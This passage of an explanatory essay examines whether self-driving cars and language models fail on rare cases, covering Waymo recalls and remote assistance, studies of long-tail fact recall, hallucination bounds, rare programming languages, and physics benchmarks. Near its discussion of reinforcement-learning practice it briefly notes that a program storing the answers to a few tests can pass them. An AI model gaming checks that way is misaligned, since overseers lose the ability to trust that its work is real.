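Here an update meant to improve the cars introduced a new fault, whereas in Koopman's arithmetic each fix removes a fault and adds none. A company whose updates added faults as fast as they removed them would never run out of faults to fix, even if there were only a hundred kinds of rare event.

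On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo then changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, and it was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. Such restrictions protect people, but they don't make the car better at handling a flood that the weather rules miss.

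Waymo had fixed the fault with police hand signals by the time it announced the recall, according to Rivers. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, also reported this recall and the one for closed lanes. In 2017, Brooks doubted that any deep learning network of the time could follow a police officer's gestures. The fix may show that software can now follow at least some of them, but more driving is needed to find out whether the fix lasts.

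Emergency scenes remain a problem for driverless fleets. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless-car companies that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The agency wanted fixes by the end of July, but The Next Web reported in August that the problems remained.

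Roadworks, school buses, floods and police officers are familiar parts of driving, so these recalls are weak evidence for premise 1. The cars repeatedly failed at things Waymo already knew about, which suggests that fixing a known problem can be harder than discovering it. The causes also varied. Failing to recognise a construction zone might come from a lack of training examples, but the school-bus fault came from a conflict between two sensible aims: moving out of a bus's way and waiting for children.

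Recalls are a biased sample, though. A company will probably issue a recall if a dozen cars make the same mistake, but it may not if each car makes a different one. The recall record could therefore miss a long tail of unrelated mistakes. Waymo accepts something close to premise 1. In August 2026, it wrote that it was "impossible to find every edge case on the road" and gave this as a reason for using simulation. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded. To test premise 1, Waymo would also need to publish the share of those cases that were of a new kind.

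### When many cars fail at once

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left nearly 1,600 Waymo cars frozen for at least two minutes, according to The Star. The following Fourth of July, when more than 100,000 people went to the city's waterfront for a fireworks show, Waymo's cars blocked intersections, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Several of the robotaxis ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. At least two robotaxis drove over exploding fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire.

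Waymo had prepared for the evening by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreeing to restrict where people could hail its cars. It also had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. The company later said that several factors had caused the gridlock and that its cars had "contributed to congestion". Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that some edge cases for driverless cars are "not necessarily edge cases for transportation". He called Waymo's failures foreseeable because crowds of this size are normal in a big city.

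Averages per mile are a poor way to measure such events. If 1,600 robotaxis each stopped for two minutes on different days and streets over a year, there would be four or five stops a day across the country, and hardly anyone would notice. If the same 1,600 stops happened in one city on one evening, they could block streets that ambulances need, but the number of stops per million miles would be the same. The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because drivers can usually get around one stopped car but not several at the same junction.

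Injury crashes in different cities are more or less independent, so each additional million miles gives Waymo more evidence about its crash rate. In a blackout, though, every car in the area faces the same conditions at the same time. Engineers can learn a lot about that blackout from 1,600 stuck cars, but it is still only one blackout. A larger fleet drives more miles per year but doesn't encounter more blackouts, hurricanes or earthquakes. If Waymo's cars have never driven through a major earthquake, the fleet's 271 million miles contain no direct evidence of how they would respond to one.

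A larger fleet therefore makes these events more serious but not much easier to learn from. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars. If it does, and each city keeps the same share of the fleet, a blackout like San Francisco's could stop about five times as many cars as it would with a fleet of 4,000.

### When a car asks for help

When a Waymo car's software is unsure about a scene, the car can send a question to a remote assistant and act on the answer. Koopman gives the example of a car that can't tell whether a traffic light is red.

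NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a remote assistant's mistake in Austin. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus. The Waymo's system sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

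The Waymo would have done better without advice, because its software had correctly stopped for the school bus, which five human drivers failed to wait for. Waymo could program its cars to stay stopped whenever they detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. But then an assistant could no longer release a car whose software had mistaken another vehicle for a school bus.

Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to work. The car has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the scene, which may include something the car passed before requesting help, such as a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Finally, assistants have to make few dangerous mistakes, because a car that is uncertain about a red light has no good way to correct a wrong answer.

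The Austin car met the first condition but failed the last. The freeway cars had trouble with the first, because software that does not recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask about it. Koopman told The New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is prone to overconfidence when it is in one. Remote assistance can therefore help most with the rare events that the software recognises as difficult.

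Assistants also become scarce when many cars need them at once. Suppose 1,600 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Fourteen assistants could barely keep up if the questions arrived evenly. If every car asked at the same moment, the last would wait nearly an hour. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced.

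Koopman argues that by using human assistants, the industry has "already admitted defeat" on training cars to handle every rare event. Waymo replies that assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. It also cites an outside audit that judged the cars autonomous by industry standards. Both accept, however, that the service currently depends on people to handle some rare events.

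Sceptics can still defend premise 2, the claim that deep learning fails on cases unlike its training data, because Waymo's crash figures measure a combination of learned software, detailed maps, restricted operating areas and human help. According to Waymo, the cars also have a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. The success of this combination is evidence against premise 3 but doesn't settle premise 2.

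The strength of the sceptics' case depends on why the cars request help. If most requests are about getting out of a blocked street, a car without an assistant would be slow but safe. If many are about red lights and school buses, some of the cars' safety record is due to the assistants. Waymo could test this by running past requests through its simulator without the assistants' answers and recording what the cars do.

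### Safe on average, unreliable in rare cases

Koopman believes that there are too many kinds of rare events for training to cover, and that larger fleets will keep encountering new ones. He told Business Insider that a company with a hundred cars can no longer ignore events that were once rare enough to ignore. Waymo points out that its cars already injure far fewer people than human drivers do, which is compatible with Koopman's view.

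At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet should encounter a once-per-million-mile event about four times a week and a once-per-hundred-million-mile event about twice a year. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait an average of 100 years for the more common event and 10,000 years for the rarer one. Total incidents can also rise while the cars improve. Waymo's fleet grew more than fivefold between early 2025 and August 2026. If each car drove as far as before and had half as many incidents per mile, total incidents would still almost triple.

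The two views are compatible mainly because most of the injuries Waymo avoids come from ordinary crashes. Over the distance that Waymo's cars covered, average drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Average drivers would also have had 72 single-vehicle injury crashes, and Waymo had 2. Waymo notes that its cars are designed to avoid speeding and can't be drunk or distracted. A car can prevent many crashes in these ways even if it is bad at interpreting unusual scenes, such as a row of traffic cones.

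Most of the reported failures on rare events led to delays or near misses. In the recall documents, Waymo reported at least 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones during 2026. If one in five of them had seriously injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen from three serious crashes to about eight, compared with 58 for average drivers. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it excludes the freeway events, but even this pessimistic assumption about them would change the average only slightly.

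Road workers would have good reason to object to this calculation, because they face a new danger from the cars while most of the benefits go to other people. Luck may also partly explain why nobody was hurt, and Koopman warns that "getting lucky doesn't scale". On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, where drivers ought to take special care, and NHTSA opened an investigation. But children near schools are not rare, so the accident is weak evidence about how the cars handle rare events.

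Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on the standard. Waymo's cars have met a demanding standard for injuries on city streets. By December 2026, they had not met California's standard for driving on freeways, and NHTSA was still investigating whether they reliably stopped for school buses. The service has kept growing, but these problems have limited where the cars can go.

The claim that rare failures seldom hurt anyone also depends on which harms people count. If a patient dies because robotaxis delayed an ambulance, the death will not appear in Waymo's crash figures. To measure that kind of harm, a regulator would have to record how long driverless cars delay emergency vehicles and compare that with the delays human drivers cause.

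## The long tails of text and code

Driverless fleets can test the sceptics' claims about roads, but premise 4 is that language and other open-ended tasks have long tails of the same kind. Text has at least four tails: rare words and constructions, facts about obscure people and places, human languages with little text, and unusual requests from users. Code has others, such as rarely used programming languages.

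Badhe and colleagues instead sort rare knowledge by subject, into linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal categories. For cultural knowledge, they cite a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Temporal knowledge includes events after a model's training ended and history that few web pages discuss. The categories overlap. For example, a question in Sepedi about a filing deadline that a lower court changed last month is linguistic, domain-specific and temporal.

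### Words, facts and requests

If word counts in an English text followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of exactly 1 and were rounded down to whole numbers, half of the different words would appear once and 80% fewer than five times. This very long tail causes little trouble in English. A language model processes text as tokens, so it can assemble an unfamiliar word from familiar pieces, and the rest of the sentence often makes the meaning clear. Most long sentences are new as well, but they follow the same grammar as old ones.

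Facts about obscure people, places, organisations and other entities have a similar tail. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, a collection of facts about 1.6 million entities that researchers extracted from a language model. Of these entities, 55.6% occur once and 83.6% occur fewer than five times. The web's tail is probably longer, since a model can't list real entities it never learned about. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata, a large public database, though the model may have invented some of those.

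These percentages are shares of entities, not of mentions. A famous entity can occur thousands of times, so the entities that occur once make up a much smaller share of all mentions. The missing mass depends on mentions, so we can't use the 55.6% to estimate how often a user will ask about something new.

Requests are harder to count. Two people may ask for the same recipe in different words, while two requests that differ by one word may need different answers, like Koopman's two stop-sign scenes. A chatbot company would have to decide which requests in its logs count as the same kind before it could estimate how often new kinds appear. Many odd requests combine common parts, such as a wedding speech in the form of a tax return. A model that can write both may need no example of the combination.

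### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested how a model's ability to recall a fact depends on the number of training documents that mention it, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text to record the entities mentioned in each document, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they could then count the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

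The number of documents that mention both entities is a rough measure. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mentioned just one of the two entities worked less well. When the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, those counts no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

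BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The rare questions were not simply harder, since on a second set of questions, human annotators who could see the source text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models did about equally badly on questions that originally had few, since even the first had hardly learned those answers. The second model also trained for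 30% fewer steps, which could explain a small part of the drop.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but the gains came slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15, still about 5,700 times BLOOM's size. The researchers also didn't expect collecting more text to help much, because five datasets from different sources largely covered the same facts.

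Models did much better when they could look facts up. When the researchers gave them the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, they were most accurate on the rarest questions, as people had been. In a more realistic test, a keyword search chose three paragraphs for the model to read. This improved accuracy at every level of rarity, and most of all on rare facts, even though the search was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for them.

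### What current models recall

Model size still matters for rare facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on questions, such as what a little-cited computer scientist works on, at seven levels of obscurity. Among the 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning.

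On the second-hardest level, GPT-5 answered 44% of questions correctly and the later GPT-5.5 answered 67%. On the hardest, leading models scored 22% to 28%, partly through lucky guesses. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them, so low scores on the hardest level are partly a result of the design. Models' recall of obscure facts has also improved quickly. Li has long tested models by asking about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly described the contest as real but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

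Other tests measure obscurity independently of what models can answer. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factual accuracy in long-form writing ranged from 74% to 88% for well-known entities and from 50% to 63% for obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) separates missing facts from false ones and found that obscurity mostly made GPT-5.4's answers less complete. Its answers included 39% of the facts about the best-documented entities and 24% about the least-documented, but between 75% and 79% of their claims were correct at every level of documentation.

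A model may also have stored a rare fact without being able to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply a fact when given the text that comes before it in a Wikipedia article, and then whether they could answer a question about it without that context. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. When it reasoned before answering, these figures rose to 83% and 96%.

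Badhe and colleagues describe two ways a stored fact can become hard to retrieve. Training on human feedback can teach a model to avoid answering obscure questions, and common methods for choosing the next token discard unlikely candidates, which may include the right one. The results from Calderon and colleagues apply only to facts that appear in Wikipedia, and other facts, such as a village court's rules, may never have been in the training data.

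Facts at the far end of the tail are also difficult to check. *LLMpedia* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to write about a million encyclopaedia articles. In a random sample of 1,000, Wikipedia covered only 567 of the subjects. Even for those, the evaluation could not verify 30.5% of the claims, though it found only 1.2% to be false. The paper argues that benchmarks with fixed questions miss the long tail because somebody had to know the answer to write the question.

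The newest models do well on broad tests of professional knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and gives no answer or only a partial one to the remaining 9%. Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The published scores don't separate rare facts from common ones.

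### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives its lower limit on the rate of made-up facts from the way pretraining works. Suppose a share r of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear only once. By the Good–Turing argument, r is also roughly the chance that the next birthday statement will concern someone whose birthday is not yet in the data.

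Sentences about birthdays usually give a date instead of admitting ignorance. A model that imitates them will therefore tend to give a date for the new person too, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate on birthdays should then be at least about r. The paper proves that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ r − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million statements, an r of 20% and no miscalibration, the model must get at least 18% wrong. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, which is close to the lower limit.

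When a well-calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The theorem needs only a weaker condition, which compares the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers with how often those answers appear in the data. If δ, the difference between these two totals, is not zero, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training penalty, so pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero.

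The limit applies only to a model that has been pretrained and not trained further. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes a way to reduce false answers by miscalibrating a model so that it favours facts it has learned well. Developers can also train a model to admit ignorance, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. The paper suggests telling models to answer only if they are, for example, more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of wrong answers shows that a model can learn this kind of caution.

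The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as the product of two numbers. The limit barely applies to some arbitrary facts because they appear many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the titles of published articles as an example. So when a chatbot invents a reference, the cause must be something other than this statistical limit.

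### Human languages with little text

People speak about 7,000 languages, and new ones seldom appear. Developers can therefore list the languages their models handle badly, which nobody can do for unexpected road events. The difficulty is finding enough text in those languages.

Badhe and colleagues note that systems that split text into tokens often suit English and break words in other languages into many small pieces, which makes patterns harder to learn. The studies they cite found that models were more likely to produce unsafe content and stray from instructions in languages with little text. Models can also struggle with varieties of well-documented languages, and often failed at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standard English. They also did worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, even when they seemed to understand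 what the user wanted.

Some tasks are rare even in languages with plenty of text. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig et al., 2026) collects 300 programming tasks specific to ten languages, including Arabic, Czech, German and Japanese. They involve things like character encoding and local conventions. The best of six leading models passed 63.1%, and all six failed many of the same tasks. But the tasks have no direct English equivalents, so the score can't show how much the language itself adds to the difficulty.

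### Rare programming languages

Researchers can set the same problem in many programming languages and have a computer check the answers. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave them to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini.

| Programming languages | Public repositories on GitHub, per language | Problems solved |
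|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 million to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

The best score in the middle row is close to the best for Python and Java, although even R has only about a twentieth as many repositories as Python. Success then falls sharply for Gleam and MoonBit. The models' training data contained even less of these two languages than the table suggests, because most of the repositories appeared after March 2024, the latest known training cutoff for the models. Further training on the little code available brought success on the hard problems to about 15%, and combining the weights of two versions of a model raised it above 25%.

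These models are old by late 2026, and a programmer could normally consult a manual. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Cangjie, a language released in 2024. GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the tasks unaided and 50.4% with a syntax summary of 2,146 tokens, a few pages of text. As an agent that could read the documentation, run the compiler and revise its code, it solved 66.9%.

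More than four-fifths of the unaided failures across all the models contained syntax from other programming languages. The models seemed able to solve the problems but not to write the solutions in Cangjie. One short summary therefore fixed many failures at once, much like a repair that covers a whole family of road events in the earlier arithmetic. By contrast, giving GPT-5 a working Python solution along with the summary lowered its score on short functions from 64% to 44.5%, because it copied Python habits that the Cangjie compiler rejected.

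Tools make an even bigger difference in esoteric languages, which are programming languages designed as curiosities. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), the best models solved every problem in Python, but no model, GPT-5.4 included, solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems in four of these languages to agents that could run and correct their programs. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. On a standard benchmark of mostly Python repairs, all six agents in the study scored within seven points of one another.

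The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code in the esoteric language. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this for Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from solving 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents therefore relied heavily on a common language to work in a rare one. The problems were also short exercises, such as sorting a list, and much simpler than maintaining a large program.

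*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) uses larger tasks, drawn from 202 real software issues in 13 languages, including Clojure and Swift. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% of them per attempt. The languages were chosen because similar benchmarks had given them little attention, but they aren't necessarily rare in training data. Kotlin and Swift, for example, are widely used for phone apps. The benchmark has no matching Python tasks, so the score shows that a strong agent can work in these languages but not whether it works as well in them as in more common ones.

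The gap between common and rare programming languages has therefore narrowed a great deal for strong agents that can run their code, at least on short problems. It remains wide for weaker models and for models that write code without help. To measure the gap for the newest models on realistic work, researchers would need to set the same large tasks in both common and rare languages.

### Libraries, private code and hardware

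These benchmarks give only indirect evidence about little-used libraries (collections of ready-made code), private codebases and unusual hardware. The Cangjie results suggest that libraries are a separate obstacle from syntax. Cheng and colleagues traced about 35% of the failures that remained after models had the syntax summary to library calls that were wrong or did not exist. A library that changes after a model's training ends could cause the same mistakes, because the model may keep using the old version's functions.

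Public training data lacks private codebases and the special-purpose languages that some companies design for their own use. But an agent working for a company can read that company's code. Outsiders have trouble measuring how well this works, because publishing the code for a benchmark would make it available for future training.

An agent writing code for unusual hardware may be unable to test it. Strong agents coped with Brainfuck partly because they could run their programs as often as they liked. A program for an old factory controller might compile without errors and still fail on the machine, and the agent may have no way to run it there.

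### Text compared with the road

Researchers can count human languages, and they can at least count the entities in a knowledge base. Nobody has a comparable count of the kinds of rare events on roads, and the 100,000 kinds in Koopman's second fleet were hypothetical.

New facts probably appear much faster than new kinds of road event. Elections, court rulings and software updates produce new facts every day, while new types of vehicle, such as the electric scooter, appear only occasionally. However, an event that has long happened on roads can still be new to a fleet, as it was when Google's cars first encountered someone chasing an animal around a street.

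The main difference between driving and language is that rare cases in text and code are more often written down. Court deadlines appear in published rules and programming languages come with manuals, so a model that never learned them can look them up. Written accounts of strange events on the road usually lack the positions and speeds needed to train a self-driving car on them. Some knowledge in language is just as poorly recorded. The long tail described by Badhe and colleagues includes practical skills such as diagnostic routines, which experts often pass on without writing down in full.

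Other road users also react to a driverless car, sometimes within a second. The correct answer to a factual question, such as where Dante was born, stays the same whatever answer a model gives, and a compiler applies the same rules to every attempt. Chatbot users, however, do react to the model. They rephrase questions, try to trick it and bring it harder work once it has handled the easy jobs.

Premise 4 is plausible but unproven as a claim about the shape of the distributions. Words and entities both have heavy-tailed distributions, but nobody has measured the distribution of events on the road well enough to say that it matches. The comparison mostly fails on novelty, because the list of human languages barely grows and much of what is new to a model in facts and code already exists in writing. Text and code most resemble driving when requests are unusual or when they require knowledge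 that nobody has recorded.

The tails of driving and text cannot be compared directly because they have no common unit. Driving studies count miles and scenes, while studies of text count documents, entities or questions. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind not seen before, has no units, but it depends on how people sort cases into kinds. If a chatbot company started sorting recipe requests by ingredient, its estimate of the missing mass would rise even though its users were asking for the same things as before.

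## Whether language models cover rare tasks or generalise to them

Premise 2 of the sceptics' argument is that deep learning fails on cases unlike its training data. Language models often do well at rare tasks, but this is evidence against the premise only if their training data contained nothing similar.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program in Lua that converts dates to the Ethiopian calendar, and the program works. There are three likely explanations:

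- Near copy: somebody had already put such a program on the web, and the model reproduced it with small changes.
- Combination: the web had no such program, but it had plenty of Lua code and many explanations of the calendar, and the model put the two together.
- Practice: after pretraining, the developer had the model write thousands of date programs and used a computer to test them.

Each explanation predicts different failures. The user could ask for an invented 14-month version of Ethiopia's 13-month calendar. If the model depends on near copies, it should get this wrong, because no web page describes such a calendar. If it combines parts, it should manage the extra month but struggle when one of the parts is rare, such as a programming language with hardly any public code. If its success comes from practice, it should do well when a computer can test the result, but improve much less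 on questions such as whether a wedding invitation should use the Ethiopian date.

Coverage alone explains a model's success only on tasks that nearly copy its training examples. A model that combines parts needs training examples of the parts but generalises to the whole, and there are far fewer parts than combinations. Practice adds coverage because the model's successful attempts become training examples, but users still ask for tasks that the developer never set.

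### Looking for copies

Researchers usually look for copied test questions by searching the training data for runs of, say, a dozen consecutive words from the test. A question counts as contaminated if one of its runs appears there. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites several such studies, which found that many common benchmarks contain a high percentage of contaminated questions.

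Text matching can miss rephrased copies of a test question, because they may share no long run of words with the original. Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that such copies can still affect a model's score. Matching can also overstate the effect of copies, since a model may be able to solve a question without having seen it in training. Outsiders can't search for matches if the developer keeps the training data private.

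Another approach is to write new problems and keep the answers off the web, but then few people have checked the answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations, and that leading models had nearly saturated the main physics benchmarks. Some apparent failures of generalisation are therefore grading errors.

### Tracing answers to documents

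Ruis and colleagues tried to find out which training documents a model relies on when it reasons. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how much less probable its answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and ∇f(θ) shows how small changes in the weights affect f, the log-probability of the model's answer. H, a matrix of second derivatives, adjusts for how sharply the training penalty curves in each direction. A document with a score of 1 raises the log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

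The researchers scored 5 million documents from the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were simple, and each covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

For the smaller model, the answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents, while answers to the reasoning questions appeared there only twice. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Absence from the sample does not fully explain why so few reasoning answers appeared, because less influential documents contained steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

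The influential documents for reasoning questions often described a procedure. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, and many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. At least one such explanation was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

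This is good evidence that the models did not rely on near copies, but it supports only a modest kind of combination, in which a model applies a well-documented procedure to new numbers. Documents that influenced answers to one type of reasoning question mostly did not influence answers to another. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained so many relevant explanations. They accept that models can retrieve memorised answers in other cases.

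*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training improved the later learning. Since the abstract data contained no useful facts, the models must have picked up some more general skill in handling information.

### Practice that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning can supply examples that nobody has written. With code, one common form of it works like this:

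1. The developer takes a working program that has a set of tests, and deletes one of its functions.
2. The model makes several attempts, say 16, to write the missing function.
3. A computer runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training procedure compares each score with the average, then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.
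5. The developer repeats this with many other programs, and with harder tasks as the model improves.

If two of the 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.125, so each success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task would fail all 16 times in 98% of cases, so practice works only on tasks the model can already solve occasionally.

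A developer can create a million tasks that never appeared on the web by deleting a different function from each of a million programs. Public code consists mostly of finished programs, so a model practising on these tasks also produces a new kind of data, long records of making a mistake, reading the error message and trying something else.

Similarly, in mathematics, a program can generate equations with known solutions, or the model can write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A model can therefore use Lean to practise on statements that no human has proved.

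The checks have gaps. If a test tries only three inputs, a program that stores those three answers will pass. The collection of practice tasks also has its own long tail, which consists of the tasks its designers did not think to include.

Developers of leading models rarely publish their practice tasks, so the evidence for practice is indirect. Small models have improved at reasoning but, in Li's test, not at recalling obscure facts. Practice would explain this difference, since solving equations teaches a model nothing about little-cited computer scientists. Better pretraining text could also have contributed.

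### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

A counterfactual task changes one rule of a familiar task. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands addition can adjust to base 9, but someone who has memorised sums will probably answer 81.

Ruis and colleagues list five papers from 2022 to 2024 on the brittleness of early language models' reasoning, and say all five found that the reasoning depended on how often similar problems appeared in the training data. Marcus often cites altered versions of the river-crossing puzzle, in which a traveller must ferry several things across in a small boat. Hoffmann writes in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Marcus from around the end of 2024, that models gave solutions that resembled the right one but included illogical steps or details that were not in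 the question. Marcus told Hoffmann that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

*PHYRD* (2026) tests models on 63 problems that require deriving a published physics result and 43 that require working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. It checks the argument as well as the final answer, because an invalid derivation can still produce a correct number. The remaining failures involved missing arguments and misunderstood theory as well as algebra slips.

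### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less. As far as the researchers knew, none of the answers was public when they ran the test. They gave each problem to five AI agents that could write and run programs, once with web search and once without.

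| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Twenty months earlier, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) had found in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that models failed to solve most of the benchmark's research-level problems. The two sets of problems differ, but Chandra and colleagues judged theirs more advanced on average than those in existing collections.

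Contributors usually made a problem by changing something in one of their recent papers, so many are counterfactual tasks. In one, the solver must calculate the Page time, a quantity from the study of black holes, in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper does the calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to find the paper or remember its method, rework the equations, and write a program that handles points where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

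A close example can mislead a strong model as well as help it. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake we would expect from models that rely on near copies. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem with and without web search. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting data from a relevant paper even though the question specified different data. It did not make this error without web access. In the Cangjie test, a Python solution similarly misled GPT-5.

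The answers may have leaked, since some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But leaks can't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's score. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the experts had made subtle errors and GPT-6 Astra was right. A model that had copied the experts' solutions would have repeated those errors.

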